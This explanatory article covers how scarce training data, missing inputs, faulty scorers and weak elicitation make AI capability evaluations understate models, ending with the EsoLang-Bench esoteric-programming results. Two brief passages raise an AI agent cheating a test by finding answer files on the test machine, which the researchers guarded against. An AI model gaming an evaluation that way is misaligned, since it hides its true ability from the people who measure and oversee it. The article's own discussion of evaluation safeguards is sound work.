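# How scarce training data and missing inputs make capability evaluations understate what learned models can do

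## What a success rate measures and what it leaves open

A capability evaluation tests what a machine-learning model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, checks each result and reports the share that the model solved. Developers use these tests to compare models, companies use them to choose a product, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone attack computer systems. The reported share is sometimes too high, for instance because the answers had leaked into the training data. It can also be too low, for instance because a clumsy prompt made the model fail tasks it could have solved, or because the scorer rejected correct answers. An underestimate is more serious in a risk assessment than in a product comparison, because it can hide a danger.

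### From tasks to a number

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, explains how to select an existing test of this kind, run it and debug it. For present purposes an evaluation has four parts:

- The tasks. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks that many evaluators share) may hold multiple-choice questions, programming problems or requests for a longer piece of work.
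- The inputs. For each task the model receives some wording, perhaps a few worked examples, perhaps files.
- The test procedure. This covers the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the amount of reasoning it may write out before answering, and even the company whose servers run it.
- The scorer. It may be a program that checks answers against a key or runs tests on submitted code, or a second language model that grades against a written rubric.

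The success rate is the share of test tasks that a model solves under one stated test procedure. Changing the procedure can change the rate. More reasoning effort generally raises performance, according to the guide, and different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities by limiting the length of its input or storing its parameters at lower precision.

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, write this dependence as a formula. The score on benchmark b is

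s_b = M(D_b, π, δ, ρ, f_θ) + ε_b

where D_b is the set of tasks, π the way of prompting, δ the method of generating text from the model, ρ the rule for extracting and scoring answers, f_θ the model, and ε_b noise from such things as ambiguous questions. M is the whole operation that turns these into one number. The model is one argument among five.

Li and colleagues trained an existing model further, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, to 25.14. In the outputs, the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because the new training had left out the signal that teaches a model where to stop. When they restored that signal and kept the training data unchanged, the score rose to 66.44, above the original model's. The repair changed the model, so this is not a pure case of one model under two procedures, but 25.14 was a badly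 misleading measure of its reasoning.

### Three readings of one score

People take a success rate to mean at least three things. The narrowest is that the model solved, say, 60% of a particular set of tasks with a particular prompt and scorer. If the evaluator ran the test honestly, this claim is hard to dispute.

A success rate can also be read as a measure of reliability in use, which is what a customer usually wants to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) divides reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failures, and safety. An average success rate does not establish any of these, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, also notes.

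The third reading is capability, which here means the highest success rate a model can reach on a task type using any procedure within stated limits on tools, attempts, compute and adaptation. Adaptation includes further training. A task type is a group of tasks that need the same skill or share the same form, such as one class of chemical reaction or one programming language.

A model can be capable of solving a task without solving it reliably. Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on every task, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its pass@4, the share of tasks it solves in at least one of four attempts, is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. This is the relevant figure for someone who can easily check the answers and keep a correct one. The share it solves on all four attempts is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, which is the relevant figure for someone who needs the same task done right four times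 in a row.

The budget belongs in the definition because capability often depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes tests of an older model, GPT-4-turbo, on the cooperative card game Hanabi. With added steps that made the model reason about its partner's beliefs and verify its own moves, it reached about half the maximum score. Without them, it made fatal errors in every trial. Whether GPT-4-turbo can play Hanabi therefore depends on whether the budget includes the added steps.

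### Notation

Most tests mix several task types. For task type t, let w_t be its share of the test (the shares add up to 1), s_t the measured success rate on it, and c_t the capability under the stated budget. The reported score is then

S = Σ w_t s_t

and the understatement on type t is c_t − s_t. Over the whole test the understatement is the weighted sum Σ w_t (c_t − s_t).

Suppose a common task type makes up 90% of a test, with a measured rate of 0.80 and a capability of 0.85. A rare type makes up the other 10%, with a measured rate of 0.10 and a capability of 0.70. The reported score is 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73, which understates capability by 0.045 + 0.060 = 0.105. The rare type accounts for more than half of that gap despite having a tenth of the weight, but a reader couldn't tell this from the reported score alone.

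An evaluator never observes the capability c_t directly, and can only find better procedures and watch s_t rise. The notation does not guarantee that c_t − s_t is positive, since luck and faulty scoring can push s_t above c_t. Establishing exactly when S is a lower bound on the capability requires a separate proof.

### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

One valid success is enough to show that a model can do a task within some budget. A failure rules out only the procedure that the evaluator tried, so an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool and sequence of attempts that the budget allows to show that the model cannot do the task.

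A success must be valid to show that a model can do a task. A blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and a model that finds the answer file on the test machine has not solved anything. One success also doesn't show how often further attempts would work, so it does not fix c_t for the task type. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against inferring a general capacity from one success, or its absence from one failure. The asymmetry between success and failure concerns the narrower claim that the model can do this particular task.

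How strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how often a model with that ability would succeed under the test procedure. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a model can do a task, and a model that can't do it never succeeds. If an able model would succeed 95% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model is able to about 5%. If an able model would succeed only 10% of the time, because the prompt is confusing or a tool is missing, one failure lowers it only to about 47%. Repeating the test helps only if the failures are independent. Ten independent failures under the second procedure would lower the probability to about 26%, but if the same missing tool blocks either every attempt or none, ten failures leave it at 47%.

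*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have mental states, says that a failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks an ability only when no other explanation is equally good. Its example is the word "strawberry", which a language model may receive in chunks, as "str", "aw" and "berry". If the model then miscounts the letters, the fault may lie in its input, much as a person with blurred vision may misread a chart.

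### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced this problem long before language models. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion. Fluent speakers lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

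*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how babies drop their toys with no apparent thought of where they will land. This might suggest that babies do not expect objects to fall, but it may only reflect poor control of their hands. So psychologists tested infants with puppet shows, which they could watch without using their hands. The infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, which showed that they did expect objects to fall.

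Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but they also lack the vocal tract for it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He picked up some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. His failure is much better evidence of a real lack of ability than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle. Likewise, a model's low score is better evidence that it lacks a capability when evaluators have removed obvious obstacles such as scarce training data or missing inputs.

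Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers use the distinction to discount successes but hardly ever to discount failures. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can keep a competent model from performing well: test demands unrelated to the skill, limits on computation during the test, and interference from other processes inside the model. For example, one small network had already formed a general method for a kind of addition, but leftover memorised answers still lowered its test score.

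Even the form of a question can place an extra demand on a model. An evaluator can ask a model which of two sentences is better English or, without asking, compare the probabilities it assigns to them. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities as the model's competence and the prompted answers as its performance, since a model may not use the information in its probabilities when it answers.

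People can disagree about which demands are "no part of the skill". One group of researchers found that language models matched or beat the human average on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Another group shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' results drop, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in a list, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf largely agree with the reply. The definition of capability used here avoids the dispute but gives two answers, because c_t for shuffled puzzles has one value with a programming tool in the budget and another without it. Unlike competence in Chomsky's sense, which is a claim about what is inside a mind, capability is only a claim about attainable success rates, and further experiments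 can push it up.

### Sampling error and bias

The gap between capability and measured rate has two components. Write E[s_t] for the average that s_t would approach if the evaluator repeated the same procedure without end on fresh tasks of the same type. Then

c_t − s_t = (c_t − E[s_t]) + (E[s_t] − s_t)

The first bracket is bias, the error caused by the procedure. The second is sampling error, which comes from chance in which tasks and attempts were sampled. Sampling more tasks and attempts reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

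In *R2-WAM*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested several learned controllers on a two-armed robot that had to fold a shirt. One controller, Fast-WAM, had trained on 605 human demonstrations of the task. It ran 20 times in each of four conditions, which combined familiar or new shirts with familiar or new positions, and never folded the shirt.

A controller that fails all 20 trials may still have a true success rate above zero. The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, shrinks to a single point in this case because the estimated standard error is zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate p that lies within 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n) of the observed rate, where n is the number of trials. With no successes, its upper end is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²). For n = 20 that is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%, the figure Xu and colleagues report. A controller that folds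 one shirt in seven could therefore go 20 trials without a success. With 80 failures in a row the upper end would be 4.6%, and with 1,000 it would be 0.4%.

The interval concerns E[s_t], the long-run success rate of this controller as trained and run, so even 1,000 failures would not show that the controller is incapable. The same researchers took Fast-WAM from an earlier point in its training and put it through two further stages on the same demonstrations, with no new robot practice. It then folded the shirt in 85% to 90% of trials in each condition. With either stage alone, the success rate over 80 trials was still zero. If the budget allows both stages, the capability was far above 16.1%, and no number of extra trials of the original controller would have revealed it. If the budget rules out further training, zero may be about right.

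*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider uncertainty interval because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. The report also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid, but they were more consistent from run to run on each table question. These intervals are useful, but they take the test procedure as given, so they don't account for bias in it.

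Four causes can make a success rate greatly understate what a model can do. The first is scarcity, where the training data held few examples of a task type, so the model fails at it although modest help or practice would let it succeed. The second is a missing input, which is information that determines the correct answer but isn't included in the task, such as a reagent that a chemist used and nobody recorded. The third is a faulty task or scorer. A broken task is one that no solver could pass as it is set up, and a false failure is a correct or acceptable result that the scorer marks as failed (its opposite, a false pass, is a result marked as solved although the intended task was not). The fourth is too little elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, repeated attempts or training to bring out an ability that the model has.

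## How rare task types in the training data lower success rates

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Each passage changes the model's parameters slightly, so a task type that appears in a million passages shapes the finished model far more than one that appears in ten. Later training, for instance in step-by-step reasoning, can make up for some of this imbalance, but not always all of it.

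### What a model gets from frequent examples

How often a fact appears in the training data affects whether a model can recall it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the relevant training documents for each question in sets of trivia questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model with public training data, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

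Questions about obscure facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. In a more direct test, the researchers deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than one trained on the full collection on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and about the same on questions that had had few. It was also trained for fewer steps, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy, but not why the drop grew with the number of deleted documents.

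Frequency also affects how well a model follows the conventions of a task. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in words that start with a vowel, so "in" may become "inway", "inay", "inyay" or "inhay". McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, searched a large public text collection and found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these four endings. GPT-4's accuracy at translating English sentences into Pig Latin rose with the frequency of the variant, from 23% to 42%, even though the prompt named the variant and gave an example. In one case, GPT-4 wrote the more common "inay" when the prompt asked for the "yay" variant.

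A model may also start with the wrong method. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Web text mostly uses shifts of 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (common on online message boards). GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences at each of these shifts and fewer than 3% at any other. It decoded one sentence with a shift of 8 as "Say what you, think and then be silent", when the correct answer was "But this time, there may also be another reason". The model seems to have written a plausible, nearly fluent sentence unrelated to the input instead of shifting the letters. The likelihood of the answer also mattered. With the same cipher, GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a natural sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words.

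### Unlearned and unused abilities

A model with a low measured success rate s_t on a rare task type may never have learned the skill, in which case its capability c_t is also low and the score is accurate. Or it may have learned the skill from more common tasks but not be using it on this one, in which case s_t understates c_t.

Whether a low score understates a model's ability can depend on the resources the model is allowed to use. When Kandpal and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia paragraph into the prompt, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts, and the models now did better on rare facts than on common ones. Keyword search, which sometimes fetches the wrong paragraph, also helped most on rare facts. The models hadn't stored these facts but could use them when the prompt supplied them. Their low scores were therefore about right for a model working from memory but much too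 low for a model with a search engine.

The cipher results are harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 but only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is a shift of 1 done twice, so GPT-4 might have been able to do it in two steps. But the first step would have to produce gibberish, and GPT-4 was bad at producing unlikely text, so this might have failed as well. GPT-4 may have learned a few specific letter substitutions without learning to shift letters in general. It could at least identify the letters in words, since it got 99.9% right when McCoy and colleagues asked it to spell 1,000 words.

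To test whether a model has a skill that it fails to use on rare types of task, an evaluator needs a change that would let the model use the skill but could not teach it, such as giving it room to write out intermediate steps. If the success rate then jumps, the model already had the skill. On EsoLang-Bench, a test in obscure programming languages, the same model went from 11% to nearly 100% after such a change. If the rate stays low, the model may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have tried the wrong change. Further training is more powerful, but its results are harder to interpret because it can teach a new skill as well as bring out an existing one.

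### How closely accuracy follows frequency

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, whose training data is public, and found that accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher with 24, which appears more often in that data. They then compared the most frequent tenth of the numbers with the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, multiplication accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the most frequent numbers. For addition, which the model got right 88% of the time overall, the gap was 16.8 points.

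Some of this gap may come from the arithmetic, since round numbers are both common and easy to multiply. The rare numbers were also only relatively rare, as even they appeared millions of times in the training data. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably close the gap. In one version of the test, the prompt replaced the plus sign with "#" and the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Going from two examples to sixteen raised accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2%, but the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers also grew, from 18 points to 38.5. An evaluator who adds a few examples to a prompt may therefore raise scores most on the task types the model already handles best.

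Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in models that classify, retrieve or generate images. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal, appeared in five training collections, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

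accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of training examples of the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points, b. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 takes 900 new examples, but the same gain from 100,000 takes 900,000. The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near-copies of test items do not explain it.

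These studies tested models that are now old, and the link between a task's rarity and a model's success rate looks weaker in some newer ones. GPT-4 scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words, but only 3% at the much rarer task of using the second letters. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave both tasks to o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. It scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

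Rare task types lowered o1's accuracy again when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with the same letter, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. When the encoded sentences were less likely, it decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 more accurately than one with a shift of 12. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning on the rare versions of the cipher and the letter task, even where its accuracy was almost equal. A test that limits the length of reasoning could therefore show a difference in accuracy that disappears when the model is allowed to reason for longer.

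Rare words lower models' accuracy on grammar only slightly. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, filled 67 grammatical patterns with common, rare or very rare words. They checked whether models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "This taxonomy alters this dealerships". The typical word in the very rare set was about 160 times less frequent than in the common set. The seven models scored 76% to 79% on the common set and only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower on the very rare set. The losses were mostly in patterns that require knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb has a passive form (people can be "lauded" but not "toiled"). Accuracy held steady on patterns that depend on matching word endings.

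Much smaller models have a bigger problem with rare words. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, tested 16 models, eight designs that each came in a version trained on 10 million words and a version trained on 100 million. The test groups nouns and verbs by their exact number of occurrences in the training text, from one to more than 512. A large language model wrote a sentence for each word, and the researchers swapped words between sentences to create errors:

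- For word meaning, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" becomes "The boat is sleeping on the mat".
- For inflection, "He couldn't sleep last night" becomes "He couldn't sleeping last night".
- For agreement, "The strategist analyzes" becomes "The strategists analyzes".

A model gets an item right when it assigns the correct sentences a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. To make sure the word-meaning items were solvable, the researchers replaced the rare word with the invented word "blick" and showed a large model a single training sentence that used it. They kept an item only if the large model could then pick the correct usage.

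Models trained on 10 million words scored 32 points lower on word meaning, 20 lower on inflection and 13 lower on agreement for the least frequent group than for the most frequent. With 100 million words, the gaps were 29, 17.5 and 8 points. As in the grammar study, rarity lowered scores most where the answer depended on knowing the rare word and less where a general rule was enough. This matters for distinguishing abilities a model hasn't learned from those it has but doesn't use, since a model can apply a rule learned on common words to a rare one, but to know what a rare word means it needs information about that word.

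A single example sentence can supply some of a rare word's meaning. When Algayres and colleagues put a training sentence containing the rare word before each word-meaning item, accuracy on the three rarest groups of words rose by about 5 points on average, though one of the 16 models got worse. The added sentence usually lowered accuracy on more common words and on the other two tasks, so using it throughout the test could have lowered the overall score.

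### Changing the training data on purpose

Common and rare task types may differ in ways other than frequency, so a cleaner experiment keeps the test fixed and changes the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports such an experiment with more than 500 models. The researchers took practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, scored web documents by their similarity to these questions, and trained models on the top-scoring tenth of the text.

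Models trained on this data matched the average score of models trained on data chosen by a strong existing selection method across the ten benchmarks, using 2.1 times less computation. The saving was 1.8-fold on one collection of web text and 2.5-fold on another. Scores improved on nine of the ten benchmarks. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions barely changed the result, so leaked test answers don't seem to explain it.

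The researchers also selected data for one benchmark at a time. The models below all had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 140 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, TriviaQA has trivia questions, and PIQA has questions about physical common sense.

| Benchmark that the training data resembled | MMLU | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 25.3% | 74.1% |
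| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 48.8% | 75.1% |
| PIQA | 27.0% | 17.3% | 82.6% |

The choice of data alone nearly doubled the MMLU score and almost tripled the TriviaQA score. This is strong evidence that scarcity causes low scores, but it doesn't show whether the low-scoring models lacked the ability or failed to use it. The model trained on PIQA-like data scored 27.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but 75.3% on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. These scores could mean that it lacked the knowledge for harder exam questions, or that it had some of the knowledge but couldn't handle MMLU's question format.

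In a larger training run, data selected for all ten benchmarks led to an average score of 44.2% on 39 other benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for data chosen by the existing selection method. If a developer's data happen to resemble a popular benchmark, its model will therefore score higher on that benchmark than a rival's model that is just as good overall. The experiment covered only English text and did not test whether the differences persist through the later stages of training.

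### Estimating scarcity when the training data are secret

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so evaluators have to estimate how rare a task type is. McCoy and colleagues searched a public text collection to estimate this for the cipher and Pig Latin tasks they tested GPT-4 on. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents in an open recreation of part of its training data and scaled up the counts. Evaluators can also count the public code repositories in each programming language, or the published reactions in each class of chemical reaction.

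Such estimates rank task types fairly well. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five text collections. The correlations between the rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Udandarao and colleagues also found strong correlations between the concept counts in different image collections. White and Arase used only a general word-frequency list and found that the average probability each model assigned to a sentence fell steadily as its words became rarer on the list. Even a fairly small sample of text may be enough. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026), a study of how models process metaphors, compared two frequency estimates and found that the choice made little difference to the overall trends.

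The number of documents that mention Dante, or that mention Florence, is a poor guide to whether a model knows that Dante was born in Florence. The number that mention both is a better guide. When the two terms of a trivia question appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either term alone no longer predicted accuracy. Counting documents that contain both terms is still a rough measure. In a check by hand, only a third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Repository counts are also rough, since they give a ten-line exercise the same weight as an operating system.

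A public text collection can also differ from a model's undisclosed training data. A shift of 13 was by far the most common cipher in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained fewer forum posts and more explanatory writing about ciphers, where small shifts are more common. Machine-written training text makes the problem worse. In Nemotron-CC, one of the two collections in the data-matching experiment, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are rewrites by a language model. A developer can also produce thousands of exercises for a task type that hardly exists on the web, and no search of public text would reveal them.

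Even an exact count would not determine the score. In *LongTail-Swap*, models trained on the larger collection did better on the rarest words than models trained on the smaller one, although the words had occurred equally often in each. In the metaphor study, the probabilities that models assigned to words followed word frequency less closely as the models got larger. So a proxy count is good enough for sorting tasks into common and rare groups and reporting each separately, but not for predicting how a model will do on a rare type or for correcting its score.

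### The mix of common and rare tasks

The effect of scarcity on an overall score depends on how many rare tasks the test contains. Suppose a model solves 95% of common tasks and 20% of rare ones. If 90% of the test is common, the reported score is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

If half of the test is common, the score is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%

The same model scores 95 − 75w percent when a share w of the tasks is rare, so each ten-percentage-point increase in that share lowers the score by 7.5 points. Each score is accurate only for its own mix of tasks, and a benchmark's mix seldom matches a user's.

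How far a test score understates the model depends on whether the model never learned the rare skill or learned it but doesn't use it on the test. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of common tasks and 20% of rare ones. If a better procedure would raise its success rate on the rare tasks to 90% and leave the common ones at 95%, a test with 10% rare tasks understates the model by 7 points, and a test with 50% rare tasks understates it by 35. If no procedure within the budget would raise either rate, both scores are accurate.

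The mix can also change which model looks better. Compare the first model, A, with a model B that solves 85% of common tasks and 60% of rare ones:

| Share of rare tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% |

This kind of reversal is a practical risk, because models can differ more on rare material than on common. In *LongTail-Swap*, the gap in overall accuracy between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 2.1 times as large for the rarest words as for the most frequent, and the gap on word meaning was 3.8 times as large.

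### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Benchmark designers often choose tasks because models get them wrong. This is sensible, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But the resulting score is weak evidence of how well models do on ordinary tasks of the same kind.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers started from mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and a failure would look absurd. They used the remaining questions as seeds for groups of four closely related questions.

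Keeping only questions that produce at least one error in twenty attempts can change the mix of question types a lot. Imagine 1,000 easy questions. Every model on the panel answers 900 of them correctly 99.9% of the time and the other 100 correctly 80% of the time, and the attempts are independent. The average success rate on the full set is 97.9%. Each question in the large group has a 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2% chance of producing an error in twenty attempts, so the filter keeps about 18 of the 900. Each question in the small group has a 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99% chance, so the filter keeps about 99 of the 100. The same models would average about 83% on the remaining questions. The filter has raised the weight w_t of the types with a low success rate s_t, so the overall success rate S falls although no model has got worse.

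The filter can also be unfair to the models on the panel, because it favours questions that expose their particular weaknesses, which other models may not share.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, and the top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% on a form of pass@4, where one success is enough, but they averaged 85.8% on a strict measure that requires success on every try and every related question. Their remaining errors look like unreliable use of an ability they have. The low strict scores are fair evidence about reliability on questions like these, but a poor estimate of how often the models fail at easy questions in general. The selection of failures also continues. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the launch came with a public contest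 offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models.

Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test with 2,500 specialist questions, used a much harsher filter. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the test's designers removed any question that an AI model answered correctly during testing. The models used as a filter were therefore bound to score close to zero on the remaining questions, however many of the original questions they had answered correctly.

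## Unfamiliar programming languages: from 11% to nearly 100% with the same model

People design esoteric programming languages as jokes, puzzles or experiments rather than for practical use. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. Very little code exists in these languages, so researchers can use them to test how models handle easy problems when the answer has to take a form that is scarce in the training data.

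### Eighty problems in five rare languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set models 80 short programming problems in each of five esoteric languages:

- Brainfuck programs move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the current cell by one at a time. There are no variables.
- Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, and execution can travel left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
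- Unlambda programs have no variables and do everything by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs read like plays, in which nouns and adjectives stand for numbers.

Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public repositories as these languages on the code-sharing site GitHub, judging by repository tags. The problems range in difficulty from printing "Hello World" to working out who is left when every nth person in a circle is eliminated. A program passes if it prints exactly the right output on all six tests.

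The problems themselves are easy for current models. In Python, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80, and the two other models that Sharma and Chopra tried in Python each solved 79.

Sharma and Chopra used five prompting methods for the esoteric languages. In the simplest, the model received documentation for the language and a description of the problem, and had to reply with only a finished program. The second added three worked examples. The other three gave the model up to five rounds of feedback on its program, and two of these also used extra model calls to plan or criticise the program.

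The best score was 11.2% (9 of the 80 problems), in Befunge-98. The best scores in the other languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. All the solved problems were among the easiest 20. Worked examples raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Giving models eight attempts at each problem also barely helped, and in three of the five languages no model solved anything in those attempts.

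Sharma and Chopra took this to be a real limit on the models' abilities, and their project page for *EsoLang-Bench* describes the complete failure on harder problems as "a hard ceiling on current reasoning capabilities". They blamed scarce training data rather than the difficulty of the problems, because models that can solve olympiad mathematics should be able to handle a factorial. But they acknowledged that they couldn't see the training data and that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment.

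One of the *EsoLang-Bench* authors had written working solutions to most of the problems, in all five languages, from the same documentation the models were given, which is a good reply to the worry that the documentation was inadequate. However, that author also had an interpreter (the program that runs the code) and could test and fix each solution as often as necessary, while the models got at most five rounds of feedback. The conference abstract says the benchmark imitates the way people learn a language, through documentation, feedback and experiment, but the prompted tests left little room for experiment.

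### The same problems with a workspace

In June 2026 the same researchers and a colleague published a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). They gave the problems to six coding agents, which are models set up to edit files and run commands on a computer. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

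Each agent worked through the 80 problems of a language in one long session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs as often as it liked before submitting one for scoring, and it had three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 xhigh went from almost nothing to almost everything:

| Language | Best prompted score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
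| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

Two repeat sessions in each language gave the same counts to within one problem, so luck doesn't explain the agent scores.

This is not a controlled comparison, because a lot changed at once:

| | Prompted test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
| Software around the model | Plain access with no tools | OpenAI's Codex, with file editing and a command line |
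| Memory between problems | None | Files and notes from earlier problems |
| Form of answer | Code only | Any amount of intermediate work, then a program file |
| Length limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Running the program | Never, or up to five rounds of feedback | Unlimited |
| Knowledge of the scoring tests | None at first, then inputs and expected outputs during feedback | Results only |
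| Scored submissions | One final program | Up to three |
| Language guide | Documentation with examples | A different reference card, with common patterns and mistakes |
| Instructions | Return only the program | Test before submitting, and use every submission before giving up |
| Randomness setting | Fixed by the researchers | The tool's default |
| Limits on each run | 10 seconds, and 200,000 steps in Befunge-98 | 10 million steps |

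Most of these changes favour the agent, but one favours the prompted model. When revising its program, a prompted model had access to the inputs and correct outputs of the tests that decided its score, while the agent had to make up its own tests.

An agent with a command line might also have cheated by finding the answers on the machine. Sharma and colleagues isolated the workspaces and told the agents not to look for the tests. The code they published from GPT-5.4 xhigh's work on the addition problem adds digit by digit and contains no stored answers, which is some evidence against cheating.

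The two tests also may not have used the same model. An earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* lists the same counts of solved problems under GPT-5.2, so the prompted scores in the table may belong to that older model. The earlier version also reports results for two agents that could run their programs. Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 12.5%. In the follow-up, Claude Code with the next model, Opus 4.6, solved 80%. So access to an interpreter was not enough by itself to produce high scores, and some of the jump from 11% to nearly 100% may come from newer models. The experiments within the follow-up keep the model fixed, so they are better evidence about the effect of the procedure.

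### Writing programs that write programs

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand. They ran the generated code in the interpreter and fixed the Python when something went wrong. Nothing in the instructions suggested this approach, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

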